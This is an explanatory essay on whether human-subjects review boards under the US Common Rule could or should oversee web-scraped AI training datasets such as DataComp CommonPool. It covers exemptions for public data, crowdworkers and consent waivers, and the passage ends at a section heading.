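# Institutional Review Boards for AI Training Data: What Human-Subjects Review Offers and What Dataset Review Would Need

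## How human-subjects review works and how a web-scale dataset is made

An institutional review board (IRB) is a committee that examines planned research on people and decides whether it may start. Most boards sit at universities and hospitals. In the United States, federal rules require their approval for much government-funded research on people. The system developed around medicine, where an investigator meets a patient, explains a study and asks the patient to take part. Developers of artificial intelligence instead gather billions of photographs and pieces of writing from the web to train models, and the people in this material seldom know. Boards never review most of this collection. In 2020 the researchers Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane called for them to do so. Judging that proposal requires some knowledge of how boards work and how developers assemble a list of 12.8 billion pictures.

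### From Nuremberg to the Common Rule

Written rules for research on people go back to the trials of Nazi physicians after the Second World War. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 gave the court a standard for judging doctors and scientists who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners, and it became the model for many later codes, including the Helsinki Declaration of 1964. In the United States, researchers in the Tuskegee syphilis study observed the course of untreated syphilis in poor, rural Black men. To avoid interrupting the project, they withheld effective treatment long after other patients could get it.

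The National Research Act became law on 12 July 1974 and created a national commission to identify the ethical principles that should govern research on people. Its eleven members included physicians, lawyers, two ethicists and Dorothy Height, president of the National Council of Negro Women. The commission met monthly for nearly four years and also held a four-day meeting in February 1976 at the Smithsonian Institution's Belmont Conference Center. The printed original of its report, the National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects' *The Belmont Report* (1978), is dated 30 September 1978, while the version in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, dates from April 1979.

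The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the successor of the department that received the Belmont Report, has put the full text online as *Read the Belmont Report*. The report is short and deliberately general. The commission thought detailed codes leave gaps, sometimes contradict themselves and are hard to apply, so it looked for principles from which people could derive and criticise rules. It chose three and tied each to a practice.

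Respect for persons means that people who can decide for themselves should be free to do so, and that people who are less able to decide deserve protection. Researchers put this into practice through informed consent, which requires information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission thought that medicine's usual standards for what to disclose were inadequate for research, because a research subject is closer to a volunteer who takes on risk so that others can learn than to a patient seeking treatment. It suggested telling subjects whatever a "reasonable volunteer" would need to know to decide.

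The commission defined beneficence as a duty to do no harm and to seek the most benefit for the least harm. Investigators and boards meet this duty by assessing a study's risks and benefits, including how likely and how severe each harm would be. The commission admitted that "balancing" is a metaphor and that numbers are rarely available, but it still wanted a systematic assessment, beginning with whether the assumptions behind the research are valid. It also wanted reviewers to ask whether the study needs human subjects at all. It counted families and society at large among those whom research can harm or help, but gave special weight to the subjects' own interests.

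Justice concerns who bears the burdens of research and who benefits from it. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, poor patients on public wards served as subjects, while private patients got most of the improved care. The commission cited the Tuskegee syphilis study as its American example. Under this principle, investigators should select subjects fairly. They should have a scientific reason for studying the people they choose, and should not choose them because they are close at hand or easy to manipulate.

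The Belmont Report's principles gained legal force in 1981, when HHS and the Food and Drug Administration based their revised regulations on them. In 1991 some fifteen federal departments and agencies adopted a single text, hence the name Common Rule. It stayed almost unchanged until January 2017, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview for members of Congress, *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). By then much health research had moved from patients to stored records and tissue samples, and the revision dealt largely with that shift. Researchers have had to comply with the revised rule since 21 January 2019. The Congressional Research Service already lists a new question for legislators about whether the revised protections suffice when researchers reuse private, identifiable information to develop AI.

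### One study before a board

Suppose physicians at a university hospital have a federal grant to find out whether supervised exercise speeds recovery after heart surgery. The review procedure in this example comes from HHS's *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018).

The physicians write a protocol, a document that states what they want to learn and what they will do to whom. They send it to the board with the consent form they plan to use. The hospital has promised the government in writing to follow the rule, and it must certify that the board has approved this study before the physicians enrol any patients.

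The board then meets. A majority of its members must attend, and a majority of those present must vote in favour. Before they can approve, they have to satisfy themselves on a fixed list of points, which is section 46.111 of the regulation. In plain words:

1. The physicians have kept the risks low, by means of a sound design and, where they can, by relying on procedures the patients undergo anyway. Blood from a routine check-up is better than an extra needle.
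2. The remaining risks are reasonable, given the likely benefit to the patients and the importance of the knowledge. Only the risks and benefits of the research count, so the dangers of the surgery stay out of the sum. So do the possible long-range effects of applying the results, for example on public policy.
3. The choice of patients is fair, in view of the study's purpose and setting. If every patient came from a charity ward, the board would want to know why.
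4. The physicians will ask each patient, or the patient's legal representative, for informed consent.
5. They will document that consent, normally with a signed form, unless the board has properly waived the form.
6. Where the study calls for it, someone will watch the incoming data for signs of danger to the patients.
7. Where the study calls for it, the physicians will protect the patients' privacy and keep the data confidential.
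8. If some patients are open to pressure, as children, prisoners, poor people or people with impaired judgement may be, the plan contains extra safeguards for them.

This list clearly reflects the Belmont principles but is narrower in one respect. The commission wanted reviewers to consider society at large, whereas the second criterion excludes the effects of applying the findings. This omission hardly matters for an exercise trial.

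A board can approve a study, refuse it, or require changes first. In the exercise study, its members might ask for a rule on when to stop a session because of chest pain, and for a consent form with less jargon. The form has to cover, among other things, the purpose of the study, its foreseeable risks, whom to call after an injury, and the patient's right to leave at any time without penalty. It must also tell patients whether anyone may reuse their data in later research once the names are removed. The physicians make the changes, the board approves the study, the hospital certifies the approval, and the first patient gets on the treadmill. If the board had refused, it would have had to give the physicians written reasons and a chance to reply. The hospital's managers may still block a study that the board has approved, but they may not overrule a refusal.

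Approval comes with continuing duties. The physicians need the board's agreement before changing the programme, except where a patient is in immediate danger. They must promptly report unexpected problems that put patients or others at risk. The board reviews the study at least once a year, and more often if the risks warrant it, until only data analysis or routine follow-up remains. It may send someone to observe how the physicians obtain consent. It can suspend or end the study if the physicians depart from its conditions or if patients suffer unexpected serious harm.

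Plenty of research gets a lighter review. The board's chair or one experienced member can review listed kinds of study alone if they pose no more than minimal risk, meaning the risk of ordinary life or a routine examination. That reviewer can approve a study, but refusing one requires the full procedure. Some categories of research are exempt from most of the rule, and these exemptions matter a great deal for scraped data.

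The exercise study has a written plan before anything happens, a team that answers to an institution, and a ward full of people whom the team will meet. Boards also review research on stored records, where the team meets no one, so review does not require face-to-face contact. But it does require that someone submit a plan, and that there be a clear point before which no work has started.

### From 88 billion links to 12.8 billion pairs

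DataComp CommonPool is a convenient comparison for the exercise study because its makers documented their work unusually well. Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues (2023), in *DataComp*, built it for a contest in which participants competed to choose the best training data from a common pool. The contest fixed the model, the training code and the computing budget, whereas most machine-learning competitions fix the data and let people improve the model. It used a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with the words that describe them. The team came from universities, companies such as Apple and Google, and LAION, which had published the dataset's predecessor, LAION-5B. The US National Science Foundation provided part of the funding.

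A later audit, *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), divides the dataset's construction into six steps: gather, extract, download, filter, deduplicate and release.

The curators started with data already collected by Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and publishes a snapshot about once a month. They took every snapshot from 2014 to November 2022.

They then extracted each image's web address and alt-text, the short description a web page carries for readers who cannot see the picture. The alt-text serves as the caption. Removing repeated pairs of address and text left about 88 billion candidates. The software compared only addresses and text at this point, so a picture that appeared on two websites with the same caption stayed in twice.

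The team began downloading the images only at this stage. Between December 2022 and March 2023, it tried to download about 40 billion and succeeded with 16.8 billion. Dead links and servers that limit heavy traffic caused much of the shortfall.

Software then did nearly all of the filtering. One program scored every caption on seven scales, including obscenity, threats and sexual language, and a score above 0.1 on any of them removed the pair. The curators set that threshold by spot-checking captions by hand, and noticed that the program struggled with multilingual text, acronyms and innuendo. A second program, trained on about 682,000 labelled images, screened for sexually explicit pictures. It correctly classified 97.4% of a held-out test set. Together, the filters removed about 19% of the pairs and left 13.6 billion.

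At this stage the team also ran a face detector over the images and stored the position of each face it found. In a test on 3,293 manually checked random images, the detector found all the clearly visible faces in about 91% of the images that had any. The download script later blurs the marked faces on the user's machine by default, but Hong and colleagues point out that users can turn this off.

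The fifth step, deduplication, was meant to keep the contest's scores accurate, not to protect the people in the pictures. The contest scores each model on 38 standard tests, and a model trained on the test images would get a misleadingly high score. The curators therefore removed near-copies of test images, roughly 3% of what they had downloaded. That left 13.1 billion pairs, from which they drew 12.8 billion at random. They also drew smaller pools, down to 12.8 million, for participants with less computing power.

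Hardly any of the reduction from 88 billion candidates to a final pool of 12.8 billion involved a judgement about content. Of the roughly 75 billion candidates that dropped out, content filters removed about 3.2 billion, or one in 23. Nearly all the rest were lost because the team never tried to fetch them or because the download failed.

The team's final release is a table, hosted by the distribution platform Hugging Face, in which each row holds a link, a caption, the original size of the image, a digital fingerprint, some numerical features and the coordinates of any faces. The table contains no images, so anyone who wants them runs the download script, which scrapes them from the web again. The fingerprint lets users check that the image behind a link is still the one the curators saw. Each new user who downloads the images repeats the collection, whereas in the exercise study one team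 collects the data once.

Gadre and colleagues published the table with a datasheet, a standard questionnaire in which curators document a dataset. The curators reported that no formal ethics review had taken place. They noted that LAION's team had considered board review unnecessary for the earlier dataset because the team did not intervene with the people depicted and the data were public. The curators had not notified the people in the pictures. On consent, they answered that they respected robots.txt, a file in which a website's operator tells crawlers which pages they may visit. They added that images of people, and medical images, might have reached the web without the person's consent. A robots.txt file can express only the site operator's wishes, so a curator cannot use it to learn the wishes of a person in a photograph.

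### The people along the way

A clinical study has an investigator and a subject, and each knows who the other is. A scraped dataset divides these two roles among many more people. Hong and colleagues, building on work by Khan and Hanna, distinguish eleven roles. The table applies them to an imaginary wedding photograph that ends up in CommonPool.

| Stage | Role | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Internet | Data subject | A guest whose face is in the picture |
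| Internet | Copyright holder | The photographer |
| Internet | Uploader | The photographer's studio, which posts the picture as advertising |
| Internet | Site host | The company that runs the website |
| Dataset | Web archiver | Common Crawl |
| Dataset | Curator | The DataComp team |
| Dataset | Annotator | The same team, with its face detector |
| Dataset | Distributor | Hugging Face |
| Use | Dataset user | A developer who downloads the images and trains a model |
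| Use | Model user | An employer who screens applications with the model |
| Use | Model subject | An applicant whom the model rates |

Someone who posts a self-portrait is the data subject, copyright holder and uploader at once, so it makes some sense to treat the posting as a choice about the picture, though hardly as a choice about training a model. The wedding guest whose picture was posted by the studio made no choice. If the studio attached a licence that allows free copying, the photographer gave up some rights, but the guest's rights were unaffected. Curators who look for permission tend to find it from whoever controls the file or the site.

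The model subject, here the job applicant, has no counterpart in the exercise study. The applicant may not appear in the training data or in any photograph online, yet the hiring decision depends partly on what the model learned from other people's pictures. A board that followed the Common Rule strictly would look for human subjects among the wedding guests and would have no obvious reason to consider the applicant.

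### What Prabhu and Birhane proposed

Prabhu and Birhane (2020) called for review boards in *Large Datasets*, three years before CommonPool came out. They were addressing an earlier generation of image collections, the best known of which was ImageNet, with over 14 million pictures in 21,841 categories. ImageNet had helped start the boom in deep learning, and its success had encouraged others to build larger collections in the same way.

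Their argument starts from the Nuremberg Code and the Declaration of Helsinki, which established informed consent. Medicine and psychology adopted the principle, but computer vision developed without it. As evidence, they tabulate six dataset families that contain pictures of people and list zero consensual images for each. The largest, the unpublished JFT-300M, has more than 300 million images. Tiny Images has 79 million, Tencent-ML 18 million, ImageNet 14 million in its fullest version, Places 11 million and Open Images 9 million.

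The table's totals include pictures with nobody in them. Tiny Images' creators estimated that 23% of its images, or about 18 million, showed people. The zeros mean only that the curators asked no one. Some of the people pictured had surely put their own photographs online willingly, but not to train a classifier, and no curator checked. CommonPool would add a seventh zero to the column.

Prabhu and Birhane also found that they could use commercial face-search engines to match people in ImageNet to their real names and professions. Many of these people were women photographed in swimwear or in private situations, and identifying them makes blackmail possible. Prabhu and Birhane supported their argument with a statistical census of ImageNet. They also found racial slurs among the category names of Tiny Images. After the press covered their preprint, the curators of Tiny Images withdrew the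 dataset.

They ask for "mandatory Institutional Review Boards (IRB) for large scale dataset curation processes". The request takes up one sentence in the abstract, one at the start of the section on harms, and one in the last paragraph, which omits the word "mandatory". They propose six solutions, none of which is a review board: remove offensive categories and replace images with consensual, paid ones; ask face-search engines to delete entries; blur faces; train on synthetic images; instruct the workers who label images to weed out unethical ones; and publish an audit card with each dataset.

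The proposal leaves almost everything about the board open. Prabhu and Birhane do not say how many images make a dataset large-scale, who would appoint the members, or whether companies would have to submit their private collections, which worry them most. They do not say whether the board would review a plan before the crawl or a finished dataset before release. They also do not say what would make review compulsory, whereas the Common Rule works through federal departments and the research they support. These gaps are not a fair criticism of a paper that was mainly an audit, and they do warn that a quick fix could hide the problem. But copying the existing rules would not fill the gaps. A board that insisted on the fourth criterion, consent from each subject, would have to reject all six datasets in their table. If it waived consent, it would have to apply the other criteria to material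 that neither it nor the curators had looked at item by item.

Gadre and colleagues cite the paper among the work on image-dataset safety. They adopted face blurring, one of its six remedies, and filtered with software instead of instructed workers. The paper also called for a review board, but they released the pool without such a review, citing in their datasheet the LAION team's view that it was unnecessary.

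## Which datasets the Common Rule covers

The LAION team's view that its dataset needed no board review is mostly right as a reading of the Common Rule. The rule applies only to research that involves human subjects and is either federally funded or covered by an institution's own promise to follow the rule. When researchers collect data without contacting anyone, the work involves human subjects only if the information is both private and identifiable. A project that meets all these conditions may still be exempt. A scraped dataset can escape review at almost any of these points, and it matters which, because a reform that removes one ground for skipping review leaves the others in place.

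### The conditions for coverage

Section 46.101 of the regulation, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), covers research "conducted, supported, or otherwise subject to regulation by any Federal department or agency" that has adopted the rule. This is mostly research that the government pays for. *Resolving the Human-subjects Status of Machine Learning's Crowdworkers* (Kaushik, Lipton and London, 2023) describes the rule as binding institutions that accept federal funds or have agreed to follow it. Strictly, a federal grant for one project does not bring a university's other research under the rule, though some universities have chosen to treat all their research alike.

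The agencies that revised the Common Rule in 2017 dropped a proposal to extend it to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Separate Food and Drug Administration rules cover many of those trials, but no comparable rule covers a privately funded scrape of the web.

The work must also be research, which the regulation defines as "a systematic investigation" that is "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge". Building a dataset for other scientists and publishing a paper about it easily fits this definition. Training a model for a company's own product may not, since the company wants a working product and may never share its methods.

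Gathering material for some other purpose is not research either, even if researchers use the material later. The Secretary's Advisory Committee on Human Research Protections (SACHRP), which advised the head of HHS, made this distinction in its 2022 document *Considerations for IRB Review of Research Involving Artificial Intelligence*. The committee was referring to medical records and social media posts, but the same reasoning seems to apply to Common Crawl's general-purpose snapshots. If so, review could begin with the dataset's curators at the earliest.

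Under the Common Rule, a living person can be a human subject in two ways. The first, which may be called the interaction clause, applies when an investigator gets information about the person "through intervention or interaction with the individual" and then uses, studies or analyses it. Intervention means doing something to the person or their surroundings, and interaction means communicating with them. The second, the private-information clause, applies when an investigator "obtains, uses, studies, analyzes, or generates identifiable private information" about the person, with or without contact. Scraping involves no contact, so it can make someone a human subject only under the private-information clause.

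The regulation treats two kinds of information as private. The first is information about behaviour in a setting where a person "can reasonably expect that no observation or recording is taking place". The second is information that a person gave for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect not to be made public, such as a medical record. The wedding guest in the studio's advertisement could at least argue that the photo is private, because the guest posed for the couple's album and not for the studio's website.

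Brown, Gruen and colleagues (2024), in *Web Scraping for Research*, report that boards typically treat studying openly accessible web content like observing people in public, which generally does not count as human-subjects research. In effect, boards tend to check whether anyone can open the page instead of considering what the guest expected.

The information must also be identifiable, meaning that the investigator can readily ascertain who the person is. It is hard to say whether a face or a caption meets that standard.

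Even if a board accepts that a project uses identifiable private information, the project may still qualify for the exemption at section 46.104(d)(4), headed "Secondary research for which consent is not required". HHS quotes the rule's preamble, which defines secondary research as re-using material collected for "some other 'primary' or 'initial' activity". Using the wedding photograph counts as secondary research, since the studio posted it to win customers. The exemption has four branches, and a project needs to satisfy only one. Two rarely matter for a web scrape, since one covers health information under the medical privacy law HIPAA and the other covers federal agencies' research on government records.

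The public-data branch has a single condition. As reproduced in the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, it applies if the "identifiable private information or identifiable biospecimens are publicly available". Information can be private in the regulation's sense and still be publicly available. Hong and colleagues mention a person who found their own medical records in LAION-5B. A medical record is the regulation's own example of private information, but this one was on an open web page, so the public-data branch plausibly exempts research on it. The branch has no condition about who put the record there or whether they had the right to.

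The regulation also does not define "publicly available". In an archived page for grant applicants, *FAQs from Applicants*, the National Institutes of Health explained that the drafters of an older version of the exemption had meant public sources "such as census data". Human tissue collections open to researchers but not to the general public generally did not count. An agency prepares census tables for publication, so applying the same phrase to every page a crawler can reach extends it well beyond that example, though nothing in the text forbids this.

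The exemption's unidentified-data branch also covers data that are not public. The investigator must record the information so that nobody can readily ascertain the subjects' identities, "directly or through identifiers linked to the subjects", and must neither contact nor re-identify them. This test applies to what the team records, so a researcher can read a file with a name on it, copy out only the age and the diagnosis, and qualify. Photographs fit this branch poorly because the team often wants to keep the face, and a table of links like CommonPool's leads directly to the source.

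Kaushik and colleagues write that only a board can decide that an exemption applies, and that a researcher who starts without asking breaks the rule even if the study would have qualified. Institutions often require a board's decision, but the federal text is less strict. The agencies had proposed to prescribe how institutions should make exemption decisions, but the Federal Register lists that proposal among those they abandoned. So whether a team may decide for itself that its scraped dataset is exempt depends largely on its institution's policy.

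### One scraping project at three organisations

A hypothetical team wants to collect 50 million photographs of people, with their captions, from open web pages to train a model that describes what the people are doing. The team plans to publish a paper and release the links to the photographs.

If the team works at a university and has a National Science Foundation grant for this project, the work meets the funding condition, and the planned paper and release make it research. Most of the people in the photographs are alive. The team never contacts them, so they are human subjects only if the pictures contain identifiable private information. The board notes that anyone can open the pages and rules that the project is not human-subjects research. If a member objects that some of the pictures are private, the board can instead declare the project exempt because the data are publicly available.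 Brown and colleagues name these two rulings as the usual outcomes for publicly available data. Under either ruling, the team can start without changing its plan.

The result changes if the photographs come from a closed support group for people with a skin disease. The members gave their pictures for a specific purpose and could expect them to stay within the group, so the public-data branch no longer applies. Unless the team can remove the identities, it needs the board's review. The university's board therefore has power over some scraped datasets, but not over the kind that supplies most training data.

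A non-profit funded by donations falls outside the Common Rule at a much earlier step. It takes no federal money and has made no commitments to the government, so the rule doesn't require anyone to ask whether its pictures are private. If it accepted the same federal grant as the university, its project would be assessed in the same way.

The company also fails the funding condition unless it is working under a federal grant or contract. If it cancels the paper and keeps the model for its own product, it probably fails the research condition as well, so the rule might not cover it even if Congress extended the rule to privately funded research.

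The real CommonPool involved all three kinds of organisation. The National Science Foundation paid for part of it, so at least some of the work probably met the funding condition. If the curators had gone to a board, the project would most likely have fallen outside the rule at the same step as the imaginary university's.

### Crowdworkers and the study in two halves

The interaction clause is irrelevant to the people in scraped pictures but matters for many of the people who label the pictures. Crowdworkers do small paid tasks through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk. A researcher who hires them seems to meet the clause by communicating with them and using what they produce, but the definition also requires information *about* the individual. A worker who marks the parts of speech in a sentence supplies information about the sentence. The workers in another study that Kaushik and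 colleagues describe were clearly human subjects, because each wrote seven truths and seven plausible lies, and the researchers analysed how deception varied with the workers' age and gender.

On this reading, ordinary labellers belong to the research team. Kaushik and colleagues argue that researchers have often labelled smaller datasets themselves, and nobody thinks that makes them subjects of their own study, so the same task should not make somebody else a subject. If producing data in an interaction were enough, every member of every laboratory would be a human subject. This is convincing as an account of the definition, but Kaushik and colleagues accept that it leaves the labellers' welfare to labour law and workplace rules.

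University policies differ on whether interviews count as human-subjects research when the questions aren't about people. Under Whittier College's guidance, interviews about things, products or policies may not count. Loyola University's guidance covers any published study that involves interacting with participants, whatever the questions are about.

A worse difficulty is that researchers can later use data collected from workers to study the workers themselves. Williams and colleagues hired crowdworkers to build a dataset for textual entailment, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and released it with anonymised worker identifiers. Other teams released question-answering data in the same way. Geva and colleagues then used such datasets to test whether models trained on text from one group of workers also work on text from another, and trained models to predict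 which worker had written a given text.

The teams that collected the data interacted with the workers but analysed nothing about them. Geva's team did analyse the workers, without interacting with them or holding identifiable private information. Probably none of these teams needed board review, though a single team that did both would have. This is consistent with federal guidance, which counts a study as human-subjects research if the investigator both interacts with people and analyses the results, even when codes replace their names (HHS, 2018). Under limited conditions, secondary research on coded data alone does not count.

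Anonymising the data protects workers from exposure, but it doesn't change how the researchers treated them during collection. This limitation matters most when the task is unpleasant, as when Xu and colleagues asked crowdworkers to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies.

Kaushik and colleagues propose adding "releases" to the interaction clause, so that it covers an investigator who "uses, studies, analyzes, or releases" the information. A team that gathers data from people and plans to publish it would then need approval, even if it never analyses anything about them. They admit that a determined team could get round this by collecting everything under one protocol, analysing only the part that is not about the workers who supplied it, anonymising the whole, and studying the workers under a second protocol. They therefore want boards to judge linked studies together as a portfolio. This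 would require researchers to foresee their questions, which in machine learning often arise after the data has been collected.

The amendment would not help the people in scraped photographs, because the clause it changes applies only where there is interaction. As with the crowdworkers, no single organisation has a complete study to put before a board, because Common Crawl collects the data, the curators select from it and developers elsewhere train models on it.

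### How often researchers report a review

Evidence on how often boards see this work comes from counting mentions in papers. In *Use of Formal Ethical Reviews in NLP Literature*, Santy, Rani and Choudhury (2021) searched papers from the main venues in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They looked for terms such as "review board", "ethics committee" and "consent form", and checked the 210 matches up to 2019 by hand. Fewer than 0.8% of all papers since 2006 had sought approval, and fewer than 1.3% of those since 2016.

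These percentages are weaker evidence than they seem, because many language papers involve no one a board would count as a human subject. It is more informative to look at what the boards reviewed. Santy and colleagues examined this for 58 papers. The review covered data collection, which often involved people directly, in 24 of them, annotation in 20, user studies in 12, scraping in 7 and the reuse of existing data for a new purpose in 1. At the Association for Computational Linguistics' 2020 conference, only one of the 42 papers in the track for new datasets and evaluation had obtained board approval.

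Most of the mentions came from universities, in 52 of 7,730 papers, compared with one of 841 papers from industry. The funding condition could explain this difference, but Santy and colleagues offer two other explanations. Companies may run fewer studies with outside participants, or they may collect data in a separate process that never appears in the paper. A study may also have passed a review that its paper doesn't mention, though Santy and colleagues think this is very unlikely, based on their own experience.

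Even papers that rely on crowdworkers rarely mention a board. Kaushik and colleagues cite a count of 703 such papers from top language venues between 2015 and 2020. Only 14 of them, about 2%, described a review or an exemption. Social media studies report review more often, but still in a small minority of papers. *Public, Identifiable, and Effectively Immutable* (Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 727 Reddit studies, of which only 13.9% mentioned any ethics review, mostly to record an exemption. In the same survey, 28.5% of studies quoted users word for word, which can make a pseudonymous author easy to find with a search engine.

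Hong and colleagues, who audited CommonPool for personal information, took their project to their university's board. They found passports, credit cards and résumés, and checked whether the people on the résumés had a public presence online. The board ruled that none of this was human-subjects research because the dataset came from the web. The team still kept the images on a secure server, redacted the examples it published and added false details to the descriptions so that nobody could trace the people. Under such a ruling, a team can search systematically for strangers' identity documents without having any human subjects, and it decides for itself what precautions to take.

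### The argument over public data

The best-known criticism of the exclusion of public data comes from Jacob Metcalf and Kate Crawford. As Pennekamp and colleagues summarise it, Metcalf and Crawford argue that data science is often research about people without qualifying as human-subjects research, and that the exemption for public data rests on an outdated assumption. The assumption is roughly that any harm was done when the material was published, so a researcher who reads it adds almost none.

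Scraped datasets weaken that assumption. Prabhu and Birhane matched ImageNet pictures to names, which shows that collecting and searching pictures can create a risk that hardly existed while they were scattered. Hong and colleagues review work by privacy scholars, who call what people lose "practical obscurity", meaning that hardly anyone finds a picture on a forgotten page even though it is open to everyone.

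People also publish things without knowing it. Pennekamp and colleagues study the source files that researchers upload to the preprint server arXiv with their papers. arXiv makes these files public, including comments the researchers forgot to delete, and many researchers are surprised to learn this. Three research teams have mined the files for leaked information. Although the files were unambiguously public, the teams reached different conclusions about what was ethical, for example about whether they could follow the links they found.

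Many of the people concerned do not accept the exclusion either. In a survey of Twitter users that Pennekamp and colleagues cite, 61.2% did not know that researchers use tweets, and 64.9% thought researchers should not do so without permission. The definition of private information depends on reasonable expectations, and the boards' usual presumption about those expectations looks wrong for most of the people asked. Survey answers take little effort to give, though, and they do not settle what the law should be.

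The defence begins with free inquiry, because reading what others have published and writing about it is ordinary scholarship and journalism. The revised rule excludes biography, oral history, journalism and historical scholarship from its definition of research where they "focus directly on the specific individuals about whom the information is collected". Brown and colleagues point out that journalists also scrape websites, and that activists have scraped court records to monitor the police. A duty to obtain approval, let alone consent, would help people with something to hide avoid scrutiny. It could also have stopped the CommonPool audit, since the auditors could hardly have asked permission from the people whose passports they were looking for.

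The other main consideration is the burden of review on investigators. The agencies behind the 2017 revision wanted to reduce "burden, delay, and ambiguity". They described the risks of re-using data as largely informational rather than physical, though they noted in the Federal Register that the resulting harms "can be significant". Amy Bruckman, whose work on internet research Pennekamp and colleagues discuss, warns that strictness may push researchers to avoid boards altogether.

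This defence works much better for reading than for bulk copying. A historian who quotes an old letter has read it and can judge whether quoting it would hurt anyone, but CommonPool's curators never looked at most of their pictures. The exception for journalism and history also doesn't fit a web-scale dataset, because it covers work that focuses on particular people. And the present test ignores who made the material public and how much collecting it adds to the risk, both of which seem to matter.

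A legal rule can depend on who published the material. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation has no general exemption for public data, as Hong and colleagues explain. For sensitive categories such as health or religion, it makes an exception for data "manifestly made public by the data subject". This exception could cover a patient's blog post but would not cover a leaked record.

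Still, repealing the American public-data exclusion would bring only one of the three imaginary projects, the university's, before a board. The non-profit's and the company's would stay outside because they receive no federal money. This change alone would therefore mainly affect publicly funded academics, who are more likely than companies to publish and document what they collect.

### What the federal advisers concluded, and the rule since

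On 21 July 2022, SACHRP approved its answers to ten questions HHS had asked about AI. Its members could not agree on a short description of AI, but they wrote that researchers using AI and very large datasets were taking advantage of exemptions not written for such work, so much AI research was "compliant but not necessarily adequately protective". The committee called the use of the exemption in section 46.104(d)(4) "particularly problematic" for social media posts that count as public and for medical records without names. It added that the regulatory approach was not necessarily wrong, but predated the technology.

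SACHRP then considered the few AI studies that no exemption covers. It expected that a board would probably class such a study as minimal risk, give it expedited review and waive consent. The remaining protections would mainly be fair selection of subjects and privacy safeguards. The other criteria would add little, partly because most boards would read the ban on considering long-range effects as excluding harm to groups. This is a forecast by experienced people, not a count of decisions, but it suggests that even AI studies fully covered by the rule would get a rather thin review, so extending coverage would not be enough.

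The committee also found the consent form unbalanced. Researchers must tell subjects how a study might benefit them or others, but need only disclose foreseeable risks to the subjects themselves. The committee thought the most important harms from AI fall on groups, so a form can describe the benefits to society and omit the harms. It also raised the possibility of "virtual subjects." Researchers might combine datasets and infer so much about people that the work hardly differs from research on identified individuals, yet escapes regulation.

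SACHRP recommended that HHS adopt a more nuanced definition of public and private information and reconsider whether identifiability is still a useful boundary. The revised rule already requires the agencies to re-examine the meaning of "identifiable" within a year and at least every four years after that, and the committee urged HHS to follow through. It also wanted forums for affected groups to be heard, and guidance on weighing group benefits and harms when HHS funds AI research. It cited Native American tribes as a precedent, since their sovereignty allows them to adapt the Common Rule to their own communities, which other groups cannot do. It also cited the dispute over Arizona State University's genetic research on samples from the Havasupai Tribe. The committee preferred federal action on group harms because leaving them to individual institutions would produce inconsistent policies.

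HHS has since lost much of its capacity to act on this advice. The committee ended on 31 March 2025, according to the HHS notice *SACHRP Committee*. The Office for Human Research Protections, which oversees the boards and would write any guidance, shrank to about ten staff that spring, compared with about 40 when fully staffed, according to the advocacy group Public Citizen.

The 2018 version of the rule was still in force when the Congressional Research Service updated its overview on 10 April 2026. The Service suggests that policymakers consider whether the rule's protections are adequate and whether the rule should apply at all when researchers re-use private identifiable information to develop AI. The second question is still narrower than Prabhu and Birhane's proposal, because boards do not usually treat photographs on open web pages as private information.

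The next change may well go the other way. HHS has announced a deregulatory proposal to amend the Common Rule in the federal regulatory agenda. According to the agenda entry, which the journalist Allison Gill quoted in *Trump Plans to Redefine Informed Consent for Human Research Subjects* (2026), the department wants to "redirect protective measures toward high-risk activities" and reduce the administrative load on investigators and boards. Gill objects strongly to the plan. HHS had not published the proposed text when she wrote on 20 September 2026, so its effect on data research is unknown. But if boards keep classing the re-use of data as minimal risk, a rule focused on high-risk studies would give them even less reason to look at a scraped dataset.

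## Consent when the people in the data cannot be asked

A board that accepted a scraped dataset as covered research would soon reach informed consent, the fourth criterion on its list. Asking people first lets them stay out of research that might hurt them, for reasons only they may know. A woman hiding from a former husband, for example, has good reason to keep her face out of a searchable collection, but a curator couldn't tell that from her picture. Andrews, Zhao and colleagues (2023) add in *Ethical Considerations for Responsible Data Curation* that collecting data without consent makes it harder for researchers to understand what harm the data might do. Consent also includes the right to withdraw later.

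### Three routes through the regulation

Researchers ordinarily ask people to consent to one particular study. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *45 CFR 46.116* (2019), the investigator must begin by briefly summarizing the main reasons for and against taking part, must supply whatever a reasonable person would want to know, and may not ask anyone to give up legal rights. The investigator must also explain the study's purpose, which is difficult for a general-purpose dataset. CommonPool's curators could have told the wedding guest that contestants would train image-matching models on the picture, but they could not have listed everything that later users of the links might build.

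The 2017 revision added a second route, broad consent, for this kind of uncertainty. People agree in advance to let their identifiable information be stored and used in future research, including information first collected for purposes other than research. The investigator has to describe the types of research well enough that a reasonable person would expect the studies that follow, and say what kinds of institution may get the data. The period of use may be indefinite. Unless the investigator will tell people about individual studies, the investigator must warn them that they won't be told and that they might have refused some of those studies. Before the revision, according to the Congressional Research Service, researchers whose original consent form didn't cover a new study had to find the subjects again, remove the identifiers or get a waiver. With broad consent, the board makes only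 a limited review.

Broad consent lets people agree to less specific uses of their data, but somebody still has to ask each person. A photo-sharing site could ask for broad consent when somebody opens an account, but that would reach only the studio that posted the wedding picture, not the guest who appears in it.

The third route is the waiver in section 46.116(f), which lets a board drop consent altogether. The board must find and document that five conditions are met. The research must pose no more than minimal risk, and it must not be practicable without the waiver. If it uses identifiable information, it must not be practicable without having that information in identifiable form. The waiver must not adversely affect the subjects' rights and welfare, and the subjects must get additional pertinent information afterwards "whenever appropriate".

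A board also may not waive consent for storing or using a person's information if investigators asked that person for broad consent and the person refused. This gives curators a reason not to ask, because a board can still consider waiving consent for people who were never asked.

### The waiver conditions and a scraped corpus

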